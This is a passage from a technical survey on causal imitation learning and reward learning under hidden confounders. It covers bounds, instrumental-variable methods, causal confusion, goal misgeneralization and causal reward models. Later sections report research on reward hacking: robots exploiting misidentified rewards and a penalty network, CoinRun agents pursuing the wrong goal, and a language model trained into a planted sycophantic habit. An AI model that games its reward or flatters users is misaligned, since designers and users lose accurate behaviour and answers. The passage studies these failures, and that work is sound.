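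Suppose that in some state the driver accelerates 60% of the time, and that under a candidate reward the driver averages 0.9 when accelerating and 0.8 when holding back. If a policy always accelerates there, the 60% of cases in which the driver would have accelerated anyway contribute 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to its average reward. In the other 40% the driver held back, perhaps for a good reason, and the recordings don't show what accelerating would have done. The reward in those cases could be anything from 0 to 1, so the policy's average lies between 0.54 and 0.94. For a policy that always holds back, the average lies between 0.32 and 0.92.

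The driver's average reward is 0.54 + 0.32 = 0.86. In the worst case, always accelerating earns 0.54, always holding back earns 0.32, and a mixture earns something in between, so no policy is sure to match the driver. The tail-light example is such a worst case, because the bounds allow each action an average between 0.5 and 1, and the true average is the lower bound, 0.5.

Ruan and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They assume that the expert takes every action at least occasionally in every state, and that hidden influences may affect both the reward and the next state. Under these assumptions, some environment fits the recordings perfectly but gives every policy less reward than the expert gets, whatever the starting state. Because every policy falls short in that same environment, choosing among policies at random does not help either.

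### When hidden causes affect only the reward or only the next state

A guarantee becomes possible if the hidden influence touches only one part of the environment. If it affects the reward but not the next state, the recordings show correctly how actions lead from state to state. Ruan and colleagues then solve

ν = min_π max_r Σ r(z, x) P(x | z) ( ρ(z) − π(x | z) ρ_π(z) )

where z is the state, ρ(z) and ρ_π(z) are how often the expert and the policy visit it, and r(z, x) is the expert's average reward for action x in that state. If ν is zero or less, the policy does at least as well as the expert. The expert's probability P(x | z) multiplies the policy's term as well, because in the worst case the policy earns something only at moments when the expert would have taken the same action.

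In any given state, therefore, the policy's guaranteed reward is lower than what the expert earned there. The policy can make up the loss only by spending more time in states where the expert earned a lot. For example, a small model in the paper's appendix has a good state, where the expert averages 0.5004 per step, and a bad state, where the expert averages 0.0004. Almost all the reward in the good state comes from one action, so a policy that always takes that action is guaranteed 0.5002. In the bad state, the policy can choose the action that returns it to the good state 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the expert's mixture of actions. The printed probabilities imply that the policy earns at least 0.284 per step in the long run, while the expert earns 0.264.

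The policy benefits only because the agent knows which state yields reward. If the hypothesis class also contains a reward that is the same everywhere, visiting one state more often gains nothing under that reward. The value of the game is then positive, unless the expert's actions are completely predictable from the state.

If the hidden influence affects the next state but not the reward, the agent can safely choose the action with the highest immediate reward, but it has to be pessimistic about which state follows. Suppose the driver accelerates 60% of the time and reaches a good state in 90% of those cases. Under a policy that always accelerates, the chance of reaching the good state could be as low as 54%. If the good state is worth 0.8 and the bad one 0.2, the agent should assume an expected value of 0.54 × 0.8 + 0.46 × 0.2 = 0.524, whereas ordinary prediction gives 0.74. When an action's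 effects on both the reward and the next state are uncertain, the impossibility result applies.

The two algorithms in the paper adapt GAIL. CAIL-R handles hidden influences on the reward. It multiplies the surrogate reward for each action by the expert's probability of taking that action in that state. A surrogate reward of 0.92 shrinks to 0.55 if the expert took the action 60% of the time, and to 0.09 if the expert took it 10% of the time. The agent therefore avoids actions that the recordings contain little evidence about. CAIL-T handles hidden influences on the next state by training the agent in a pessimistic simulation, where each action leads to the better states only as often as the recordings guarantee, and to the worst state otherwise.

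CAIL-R allows rewards of any form, including constant ones, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to its policies unless the engineer also restricts the rewards.

Ruan and colleagues first tested imitators on 1,000 random models in which hidden influences affected everything, and every imitator did worse than the expert. The theorem guarantees this result only in the worst environment that fits the data, and it is unclear from the paper whether the scores come from the random models themselves or from worst cases built from them. In a driving task with slippery roads as the hidden influence, CAIL-R beat both cloning and GAIL over 100 test runs. CAIL-T did best in a simulated treatment task based on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, where the hidden influences might include a patient's income or the carers' experience. The paper presents both results as graphs, without numerical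 values.

### How an instrument separates a habit from a disturbance

Economists deal with hidden causes by using instrumental variables, or instruments, which influence an input but are unrelated to the hidden cause.

Imagine a pilot who tries to keep a quadcopter on a straight line in gusty wind. The pilot's rule is to steer back by half of the distance from the line. A gust pushes the craft sideways and is still blowing when the pilot reacts, so it also shifts the steering that the recording shows:

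- position now = earlier position + gust
- recorded steering = −½ × position now + gust

If the earlier position and the gust are each 1 (right) or −1 (left) with equal probability, four cases are equally likely:

| Earlier position | Gust | Position now | Recorded steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

A clone uses the average steering at each current position. That average is 0 at 2 and at −2, and the two cases at 0 also average to 0. The clone therefore models the pilot as never correcting the course, and more data of the same kind would not change this.

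Grouping the cases by earlier position recovers the pilot's actual rule, which is to steer half a unit back for every unit off the line, because the gusts cancel within each group. When the earlier position is 1, the current position averages 1 and the steering averages −½. When the earlier position is −1, the averages are −1 and ½.

The earlier position works as an instrument because it is independent of the gust, is related to the current position, and influences the steering only through the current position. The calculation also relies on the gust having an additive effect on the steering. If the gust changed how strongly the pilot corrected, the data would generally give only bounds on the rule.

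Methods based on instruments learn a policy by estimating the action the expert intended in each situation. They don't infer a reward, so they cannot use the knowledge that more distance is better than less, which let the agent improve on the driver in the worst-case game.

### Past states as instruments

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, brought instruments to imitation learning. In their model each disturbance affects two consecutive actions, and through the first of them it also affects the next state. The state just before the disturbance is then a valid instrument. If z is that state, and z′ and x′ are the next state and action, the right policy satisfies

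E[x′ − π(z′) | z] = 0

for every z. In words, once we group the recordings by the earlier state, the policy's actions must average the same as the expert's.

The algorithm ResiduIL turns this condition into a game that needs only the recordings. One player chooses the policy, and the other tries to predict the policy's errors from the earlier state. In the quadcopter example, a policy that always steers straight has an average error of −½ when the earlier position is 1 and ½ when it is −1, so the second player finds a pattern, which it can't do when the policy is the pilot's real rule.

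DoubIL, the other algorithm, needs a simulator. It trains an ordinary clone, lets the clone act in the simulator from each recorded state to produce a new next state, and fits a policy that maps these simulated states to the recorded next actions. Each simulated state contains a fresh gust, so the state and the recorded action no longer share one. But the published listing compares one simulated state with one action at a time, while the condition above requires averaging the policy's actions over many simulated states before comparing them with the recordings. Skipping the averaging weakens the estimate. In the quadcopter example, the policy would learn to steer back by a quarter of the distance instead of half.

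An instrument must also vary enough. The example has two earlier positions but three current ones, so the condition gives two equations for three unknown actions. A rule that steers by −2 at position 2, by 1 at position 0 and by 0 at position −2 satisfies both equations. We could rule it out only by assuming that the pilot's correction is proportional to the distance.

Swamy and colleagues bound the performance gap by cκεT², where ε is the remaining error in the condition and T is the number of steps. The constant c measures how detectable a small change in action is under the noise (½ for standard normal noise), and κ is 1 for a perfect instrument and larger for a weaker one. With c = ½, κ = 2 and ε = 0.001, the gap is at most 10 over 100 steps, where total rewards range from −100 to 100. Over 1,000 steps, the bound rises to half the range of total rewards. The bound applies when the policy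 faces the same kind of wind as the expert did. On a calmer day, the policy should fly straighter than the pilot in the recordings, because it has learned the pilot's corrections without the swerves.

In three simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and controlling two walking robots, both algorithms came closer to the expert's intended actions than cloning did. The researchers also suggest testing for hidden disturbances by training an ordinary clone and an instrument-based policy on plenty of data and checking where they differ, though this test is only as trustworthy as the instrument. In the quadcopter example, the two policies match when the craft is on the line and differ more the further it is from the line.

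### Finding a valid instrument in the data

If a gust lasts three steps instead of two, the most recent past state is no longer a valid instrument, because the gust had already influenced that state. When Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) lengthened the disturbances in this way in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, the accuracy of ResiduIL and DoubIL dropped sharply. An older state would still be valid, but the engineer may not know how far back to go.

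C2L tries past states in turn, starting with the most recent. For each candidate, it finds a rule whose errors average zero given that candidate, then tests whether the errors are fully independent of it. If the candidate is valid, the errors contain only disturbances that came after it, so they are independent of it. If the candidate is invalid, the errors may average zero but still depend on it, for example by being more spread out when it is large.

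The test fails in linear systems with normally distributed noise. Errors that are uncorrelated with the candidate are then also independent of it, so every candidate passes, valid or not. Zeng and colleagues prove that some non-normal noise is enough to make the test work in linear systems, and give a more technical condition for nonlinear ones.

C2L was tested in simulators with 10 to 50 recorded runs, disturbances lasting 3 to 7 steps, and seven noise distributions. With enough runs, it picked a valid instrument more than 80% of the time in every setting, and about 90% of the time with the two walking robots. Policies trained with the chosen instrument beat cloning, ResiduIL and DoubIL. With few runs, though, an independence test often fails to detect a real dependence. Because C2L tries recent states first and stops at the first one that passes, its mistakes will tend towards states that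 are too recent.

### Hidden causes that the expert can see

Unlike a gust, a tail light is something the driver sees and responds to on purpose, so filtering out its influence would remove part of the driver's skill. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, allow for both hidden causes that the expert observes and ones that the expert doesn't. In their airline pricing example, staff consider the season and upcoming events when setting a profit margin, but the dataset omits this information. Fluctuating operating costs, which the staff don't know when they set the margin, then shift the final price.

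The expert's recorded action is x = π_E(z, u) + noise, where u is what only the expert sees. The agent cannot see u, but earlier prices and profits may give it away. The agent therefore aims for the average action the expert would have intended given the whole history h. Older history serves as the instrument, on the assumption that disturbances k or more steps apart are independent:

E[x_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

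The DML-IL algorithm first trains a model to continue a run for k steps from its early history, then fits a policy to the continuations. The published version, like that of DoubIL, compares one generated continuation at a time, although the condition is about averages.

Shao and colleagues bound the performance gap by T²(cεν + 2δ). The first term is the earlier bound with ν in place of κ. In the second, δ measures how badly the history predicts what only the expert can see, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. With δ = 0.1 and ten steps, the second term is 20, which is the largest possible gap when each reward lies between −1 and 1. The bound is therefore of no use for a tail light that comes on without warning.

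Averaging the expert's actions is also a problem when those actions differ widely. If a driver swerves left around some obstacles and right around others, depending on something the agent can't see, an agent that averages the two would drive straight at the obstacle.

Each method trained on 40 runs of 500 steps. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert without disturbances gets 1. In the pricing task, DML-IL did best and ResiduIL, which ignores the season, came second. Two forms of cloning scored close to 0. Using the history didn't improve cloning, because an agent can learn from the history only after the noise has been dealt with.

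DML-IL needs to know k, and the data generally cannot confirm it. In a further test the disturbances became independent after 10 steps, but the researchers told the algorithm a smaller number:

| k given to the algorithm | Running robot (Half Cheetah) | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

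The robot's score barely changes until k falls below 6 and then halves in one step, while the pricing score declines steadily. Too large a k keeps the instrument valid but weakens it. When disturbances in the pricing task actually lasted 20 steps, DML-IL was hardly better than ResiduIL, because data that old carry little information about the current season. Shao and colleagues warn against using the method in healthcare, where the effect of hidden causes on the action is seldom purely additive.

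### Clones that copy the wrong cue

A clone can fail even when the recordings include everything the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A clone trained on video that shows the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, while one trained on the same video with the dashboard covered drives well.

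Suppose a driver brakes for a pedestrian five times in 1,000 frames of video, for 20 frames each time, and the light shows whether the car was braking in the previous frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stretch of braking and the first frame after it, so it predicts 99% of the frames correctly. On the road, a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

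This differs from hidden confounding, although both produce misleading correlations. Swamy and colleagues, following an earlier analysis by Spencer and others, point out that there is no hidden cause here, because the learner sees everything that influenced the expert. The π-backdoor criterion is satisfied, and a clone with unlimited and varied data would learn to watch for pedestrians, since only the pedestrian explains the first frame of each stretch. In practice the clone goes wrong because those frames are rare and because its own actions lead it into situations the expert seldom faced. In the tail-light example, by contrast, even a perfect clone with unlimited data fails.

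The pattern also appears in simulated driving. de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared two clones, one of which also saw the car's recent path. An engineer comparing them on recorded data alone would have chosen that clone, because it predicted held-out demonstrations better. But it drove worse, covering about half the distance (145 against 269), needing more interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and having more collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

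### Testing which inputs matter

To find the right inputs, de Haan and colleagues train a single network that acts as a separate policy for each subset of inputs. During training, they switch inputs off at random and give the network a list of the missing ones. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, so they try only some and fit a simple model in which each input adds to or subtracts from the score.

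The scores can come from the expert or from the environment. To get them from the expert, the policies for different subsets act for a while, and the expert then says what to do in the situations where they disagree most. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, an established method that repeatedly asks the expert about situations the clone gets into. To reach a similar score, DAgger needed hundreds of questions on the simple task of driving a weak car up a hill, and tens of thousands on a hopping robot. But asking the expert did not work for the Atari games in the study.

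In the second case, the agent runs policies with different inputs and compares their total rewards. This fixed the problem within tens of runs on the hopping robot, where GAIL took about 1,500. It also worked on the Atari games. An agent whose reward is hidden can't use this method unless somebody watches each run and scores it.

None of this is necessary if the engineer already knows which input is misleading. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading input is the expert's previous action, which a clone can often infer from a series of observations. This assumption allows the paper's method to train from recordings alone.

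### Choosing where the demonstrations start

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids both questions and scores by controlling how each demonstration begins. At the start of a run, a dashboard light cannot reflect any braking. So if the engineer places the car at random positions and speeds, the light in the first frame will be unrelated to the car's state, but the view of a pedestrian will depend on where the car is.

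The method works as follows:

1. Train a network to compress each camera image into a few numbers, ideally one for each thing that varies in the scene.
2. Set the starting state at random and record the expert from there, many times over.
3. For each of these numbers, check whether some part of the starting state is statistically related both to its first value and to one of the expert's next few actions.
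4. Remove every number for which no part of the state passes both checks, and clone the expert using the rest.

Random starts matter because the variables in a natural start may share a common cause. If drivers on one route tend to start with both a warning light on and a low speed, the light will appear to be related to the state. With unlimited data, the method provably never removes an input the expert uses, as long as the expert behaves the same way throughout, responds within the chosen number of steps, and attends only to information that depends on the underlying state.

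They tested the method on images of a pole balanced on a moving cart and of a two-jointed arm. They added a marker showing the expert's previous action, using a coloured square for the cart and a moving dot for the arm. The clones did much better than ordinary clones. With the cart, they came close to clones trained on images in which a person had covered the square. With the arm, a gap remained, probably because the network had not fully separated the dot from the rest of the scene.

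The method can leave harmful inputs in place. The compass in the ant's maze depends on which way the robot's torso points, and so do the expert's actions. The compass would therefore pass both checks and the method would keep it, even though the hidden wind makes it dangerous to use. We can use random starts to find inputs that have no connection with the state, but not to tell whether a hidden cause also affects the inputs that are connected to it.

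### Choosing between the approaches

| Method | What the engineer must know or assume | Contact with the environment | Is a reward inferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL-R and CAIL-T | whether hidden causes affect rewards or next states; that they are independent from step to step | trial runs, which can take place in a model built from the recordings | yes, a surrogate used in training |
| ResiduIL and DoubIL | disturbances add to the action and last a known time | none for ResiduIL, a simulator for DoubIL | no |
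| C2L | disturbances add to the action and last a limited time; noise that makes the test informative | none, or a simulator | no |
| DML-IL | disturbances add to the action; an upper limit on how long they last; a history that reveals what the expert saw | none | no |
| de Haan and colleagues | the recordings contain everything the expert used | trial runs, plus answers from the expert or a score for each run | no |
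| Pfrommer and colleagues | the same, and an expert who reacts promptly and consistently | new demonstrations from chosen starting states | no |

Only the bounds keep the worst-case game, which is what makes it possible to use knowledge about the reward. They also require the least detail about the hidden cause, but the agent may learn only that no guarantee exists.

The drone footage fits none of these approaches well. A braking car ahead changes both how good it is to accelerate and how large the gap will be a moment later, so its tail light affects both rewards and next states. Bounds give no guarantee in this case. The driver responds to the light deliberately, which rules out ResiduIL, DoubIL and C2L. DML-IL could try to infer the light from the front car's recent movements, but each vehicle is in view only briefly, and a light that has just come on has not yet affected those movements.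 Researchers also can't choose where drivers on a public highway start.

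## How the learned policy can depart from what its designers wanted

A policy can solve the worst-case game and still do badly by its designers' standard. The hypothesis class may leave out the true reward, or the expert may have wanted something that the designers don't. The surrogate may reward something that merely accompanied success, and an error in the causal diagram can invalidate the comparison with the expert. In many of these cases, the agent still calculates that its policy is an improvement.

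### When the class leaves out the true reward

In the earlier example, the driver accelerates on a coin flip. Z summarises the traffic and is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true reward is X ⊕ Z, so the driver earns 0.5 on average. The candidate rewards have the form ax + bz − cxz, which equals the true reward when a = b = 1 and c = 2. Accelerating adds a to the reward when Z = 0 and a − c when Z = 1. The term bz doesn't affect the choice of policy because the driver can't change the traffic.

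If the engineer restricts the class to 0 < a < c, the agent accelerates exactly when Z = 0 and earns 1, as Ruan and colleagues showed. Now suppose the engineer gets the signs wrong and the class contains only a = −1 and c = −2. Accelerating then seems to cost 1 when Z = 0 and to bring in 1 when Z = 1, so the agent sets X = Z. If b is −1 as well, the candidate is the true reward with its sign reversed:

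| Z | X | True reward | Wrong candidate | Driver's frequency | Agent's frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 50% |

The driver averages −0.5 under the wrong candidate reward and 0.5 under the true reward, while the agent averages 0 under both. The agent therefore does 0.5 worse than the driver, but it calculates an improvement of 0.5 because it uses the wrong candidate.

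The recordings are the same whichever class the engineer chooses, so more footage would not reveal the mistake. A more skilful driver wouldn't prevent it either. If the driver made the right choice 80% of the time in both kinds of traffic, the agent would still set X = Z, and its calculated improvement would grow from 0.5 to 0.8. The game does not penalise a candidate reward under which the expert performs terribly, so an engineer who has good reason to trust the expert should be suspicious of a very large calculated improvement.

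### How far a broad class protects the agent

A reasonable defence of the method is that the engineer supplied false information, and that a broader class of candidate rewards would have prevented the failure. Suppose the effect of accelerating can be anything from −1 to 1 in either kind of traffic. Any departure from the coin flip then does worse than the driver under some candidate, so the agent copies the driver and earns 0.5. If the engineer is sure only that accelerating adds at least 0.5 when Z = 0, the agent always accelerates in that case, keeps flipping a coin when Z = 1, and earns 0.75. The agent departs from the driver's behaviour only where its prior knowledge supports doing so. Ruan and colleagues describe the favourable side of this when they write that their policy "exploits prior knowledge about the underlying model".

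We can put a number on this protection, provided the agent predicts its own occupancy measure correctly. For any candidate r in the class,

true gap ≤ ν + D Σ | ρ(x, z) − ρ_π(x, z) |

where ν is the value of the game and D is the largest difference between r and the true reward, after adding whatever constant to r brings the two closest. The gap under the true reward is the gap under r, which is at most ν, plus a correction for the difference between the two rewards. This correction can't exceed D times the total change in frequencies. In the example, ν is −0.5, D is 1, and the frequencies change by 0.25 in each of four rows, so the true gap is at most 0.5. That is exactly what the agent lost. An agent that reproduces the expert's frequencies makes the sum zero and loses nothing, however far the class is from the true reward.

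The highway experiment fits this account, since causal IRL only matched the drivers until it was given a hint about the reward.

The protection also depends on having the right variables. Suppose the footage records whether the car keeps a good distance, Y = X ⊕ Z, and the engineer admits every function of Y as a candidate. The driver who flips a coin keeps a good distance half of the time. So does an agent that always accelerates, since Y is then 1 whenever Z = 0, which is half of the time. Both therefore get the same average reward under every candidate, and the gap is zero. But the designers may also dislike acceleration in dense traffic (Z = 1), which the driver does 25% of the time and the agent 50%. The engineer could fix this by admitting functions of X and Z, which the footage also contains, but could not do so if the designers cared about something that nobody recorded.

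*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) measured the damage from an unrecorded variable using a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. A neural network learned a reward from comparisons between pairs of recorded runs, and the robot trained on that reward. When the network had data on the food, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time. Without those data, it succeeded 4.0% of the time, because it brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot that trained on the true reward, also without observing the food, succeeded 99.0% of the time. The robot could therefore feed someone without observing the food, but the network could not learn a suitable reward from the comparisons without data on it.

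### When the expert wanted something else

The game guarantees only that the agent performs as well as the expert, who may do poorly by the designers' standard if the expert had other aims. For example, a driver in a hurry might accelerate 90% of the time, while the designers want to save fuel and score each moment by 1 − X, where X is 1 when the car accelerates and 0 otherwise. The driver then averages 0.1. If the reward class contains both rewards for accelerating and rewards for holding back, the agent copies the driver and also averages 0.1.

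Suppose an engineer chooses the class of rewards to fit the driver's goal, which is to get there quickly. The class then contains only rewards for accelerating, and the agent always accelerates and earns 0. The result is worse even though the engineer identified the driver's goal correctly. A class based on what the designers want would contain only rewards for holding back, and the agent would earn 1. Methods that infer a reward from the expert's choices are designed to target the expert's goal, so they are a poor fit when the designers have a different one.

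Developers of language models face this problem when they train a reward model, a network that scores answers, on comparisons made by users. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that users often write the prompts themselves. A user's aim then influences both the prompt and the choice between answers, so it is a hidden common cause, like the tail light. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics and prefer answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on these comparisons may learn that everybody who asks about such topics wants jargon.

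Their paper gives conditions under which comparisons identify a reward. Each recorded choice must be the one the person would make when shown that pair, no hidden cause may link people to the texts they judge, and every combination of prompt and answers must have some chance of occurring. The data then determine how much better one answer to a prompt is than another, but not the absolute reward of each answer. If people's aims affect their prompts, the developer must also record those aims, and people with each aim must judge every type of prompt.

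Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the last requirement on a public dataset in which some comparisons concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. The two parts contain different kinds of prompts. An earlier team had added artificial labels that judge each part by the other standard, so the researchers could control how closely the rater's aim matched the type of prompt. They gave three reward models the rater's aim as an input and tested them on new comparisons, including ones where the two did not match.

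When aim and prompt always matched in training, all three models scored just under 55% on the mismatched comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. Including mismatched examples in the training data raised accuracy for every model. A network with a separate output for each aim also raised accuracy, and training its internal representation to hide the rater's aim raised it further. These designs helped most when confounding was strong but some mismatched examples remained. Neither design solved the problem when there were no such examples. The test was also easier than real use, since developers seldom know what each user was trying to achieve.

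Assigning prompts at random would remove this confounding, but the people would still disagree. A reward model trained on their pooled choices in effect ranks options by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many alternatives it beats across all the voters. This rule can select an option even when most voters prefer another.

### Rewards for what accompanied success

A learned reward can also go wrong when the people who supply the comparisons want exactly what the designers want. Tien and colleagues use the term *reward misidentification* for a reward that predicts new comparisons well but produces a bad policy when an agent optimizes it. They tested for it in three simulated robot tasks, each with a predefined true reward. They trained an expert on that reward, mixed random actions into the expert's behaviour to produce runs of varying quality, and used the true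 reward to decide which of two runs was better. They then learned a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons and tested it on 1,770 comparisons from separate runs. The success rates are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
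| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The feeding result varies a good deal between experiments, since the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time in the comparison with hidden food. In every task, the bad policy scored higher on the learned reward than the good one (277 versus 124 for feeding), so the training algorithm did not cause the failures.

In nearly all recorded runs for the feeding robot, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, where its distance to the mouth equals its signed position along the line of approach. Minus the distance and minus the signed position therefore give the same reward, −10 at 10 cm in front of the mouth and 0 at the mouth. At 10 cm past the mouth, minus the distance is −10 again, but minus the signed position is +10. The network learned something close to the signed version, so the robot gained reward by moving the spoon towards the back of the person's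 head.

The worst-case game would handle this ambiguity well if the engineer had included both rewards in the class. Suppose the expert always stops at the mouth. A policy that stops 10 cm past it beats the expert by 10 under the signed reward but falls 10 short under the other, so its worst-case gap is 10. Stopping at the mouth has a gap of zero under both. Fitting a single reward, by contrast, discards the rival explanation before planning begins.

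In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Joint speed was weakly correlated with reward in the recorded runs, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed. By spinning, the robot reached speeds far beyond those in the data, where even a slight slope produces a large reward. Removing joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs improved the policy greatly. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the network was misled there by the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward. Even with a correct list of relevant variables, which is roughly what a causal diagram provides, the network still has to learn how to combine them.

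The itch-scratching robot had this difficulty in a severe form. To succeed, it had to touch the right place, move far enough between touches and limit its force. The network had all the necessary inputs, but using more comparisons or a larger network was not enough. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred.

Rewards that predicted comparisons more accurately did not reliably produce better behaviour. With noisy comparisons, one reward that was right on 99.5% of held-out pairs led to a worse policy than another that was right on 98.5% and had learned from less data. Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the robot near the recorded situations by penalizing departures from them, which resembles the protection a broad class gives. Performance got worse because a second network had to estimate the penalty, and the robot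 learned to exploit that network too. Matching the expert exactly would have been safe, but the penalty was only approximate.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats such cases as causal confusion during reward learning. It adds that a confused agent may still competently pursue the wrong goal.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if it trains on the true reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The paper defines *goal misgeneralization* as a failure in which an agent in a new environment keeps its skills, rather than simply getting stuck, but appears to use them for a different objective and so earns little reward.

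Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It had learned to avoid enemies and cross gaps, but its training had never required it to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

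They found similar behaviour in other games:

- An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials.
- An agent trained to open chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, went out of its way to collect every key when keys outnumbered chests.

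Descriptions such as "it wants to move right" are hypotheses about what the agent learned. The CoinRun agent might instead have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, so that part and the policy had learned different substitutes for the coin.

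The researchers distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill by comparing how well two kinds of explanation predict the agent's path. In one, the agent pursues some reward, and in the other, it follows a fixed policy with no goal. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for an agent that travelled to the goal's old position, and 6.7% for an agent that got lost when its starting point changed. The calculation needs a list of possible goals with prior probabilities, and it quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

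These agents had the right reward, so the failures came from the situations they trained on. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. Several goals fit the same training levels, just as several rewards can fit the same demonstrations. As one would expect, more varied levels help. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to go for the coin after further training, without reward information, in levels with displaced coins.

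An imitator can also go wrong after it has inferred the surrogate reward. The worst-case game assumes that the agent can find the policy that solves it. Training a neural network on that game may instead produce a policy that matches the solution on the training road but behaves differently on a new one, even if the surrogate reward is correct on both.

### Causal reward models for language models

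Several groups have tried to keep irrelevant qualities, such as length or flattery, out of the rewards that train language models. This is difficult because relevant and irrelevant qualities tend to occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much such correlations reduce the accuracy of reward models. They used answers scored separately for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They then selected training data in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons that the reward models judged correctly.

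| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data with the same correlation | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Test data with a negative correlation | 64.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the 0.6 column is close to what a developer would face. Training on correlated scores accounts for only part of the drop between the rows. A difference of 4.8 points exists even in the first column, perhaps because two answers are closer in value when one is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. The difference roughly doubles, to 9.8 points, at a correlation of 0.9. Since the scores were never perfectly correlated, unlimited data could in principle separate them, unlike in the result with perfectly matched aims and prompts, where more data of the same kind would be useless.

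Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, address the problem by requiring *counterfactual invariance*, which means that the reward for an answer must stay the same if we change only an irrelevant quality, such as length. Testing this directly would take pairs of answers that differ only in that quality, which are hard to produce. The researchers therefore penalize the reward model when the distribution of its scores differs between, for example, short and long answers. One version applies the penalty to all answers together, and a "conditional" version applies it separately to the answers people chose and the ones they rejected.

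To test the method, they trained a language model on questions in which the user suggests an answer but is unsure of it. They put the phrase "Yes, you are right." in front of the better answer in 80% of pairs and in front of the worse one in the rest. After training with an ordinary reward model, the language model showed the planted habit on 92.67% of test prompts. The figure was 62.64% with the simple penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. (The paper is unclear about whether one or all of the 50 answers sampled for each prompt had to contain the phrase.)

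The penalty clearly weakened the planted correlation. But in the printed template the user's suggestion is always correct, so "Yes, you are right" was true in every prompt, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model would stop agreeing with users who are wrong. The experiment also shows a drawback of staying close to demonstrations. The language model had first learned to imitate the preferred answers, most of which began with the phrase. Standard training then penalizes departures from that starting point, which here already had the fault the developers wanted to remove.

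Equal distributions are also a weaker condition than invariance. Let Z be a binary irrelevant quality and W an independent fair coin. The reward Z ⊕ W has the same distribution for both values of Z, yet with W fixed it changes whenever Z does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. But the condition is necessary only under some causal diagrams. If hard questions lead to answers that are both longer and more valuable, a reward that depends only on value will still be higher on average for long answers, and the penalty for unequal distributions will move the learned reward away from the true one.

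The results on product and film reviews suggest that the penalty can lower accuracy, though they don't establish why. The researchers filtered each training set so that every positive review mentioned a given topic, such as food or acting, and trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative. For restaurant reviews, both versions of the penalty raised accuracy to at least 94%, up from between 59% and 79%. For film reviews, the conditional version reduced the bias by more than half but lowered average accuracy on reviews that mention the topic from 74% to 58%. The simple version raised that accuracy to 88% but left most of the bias.

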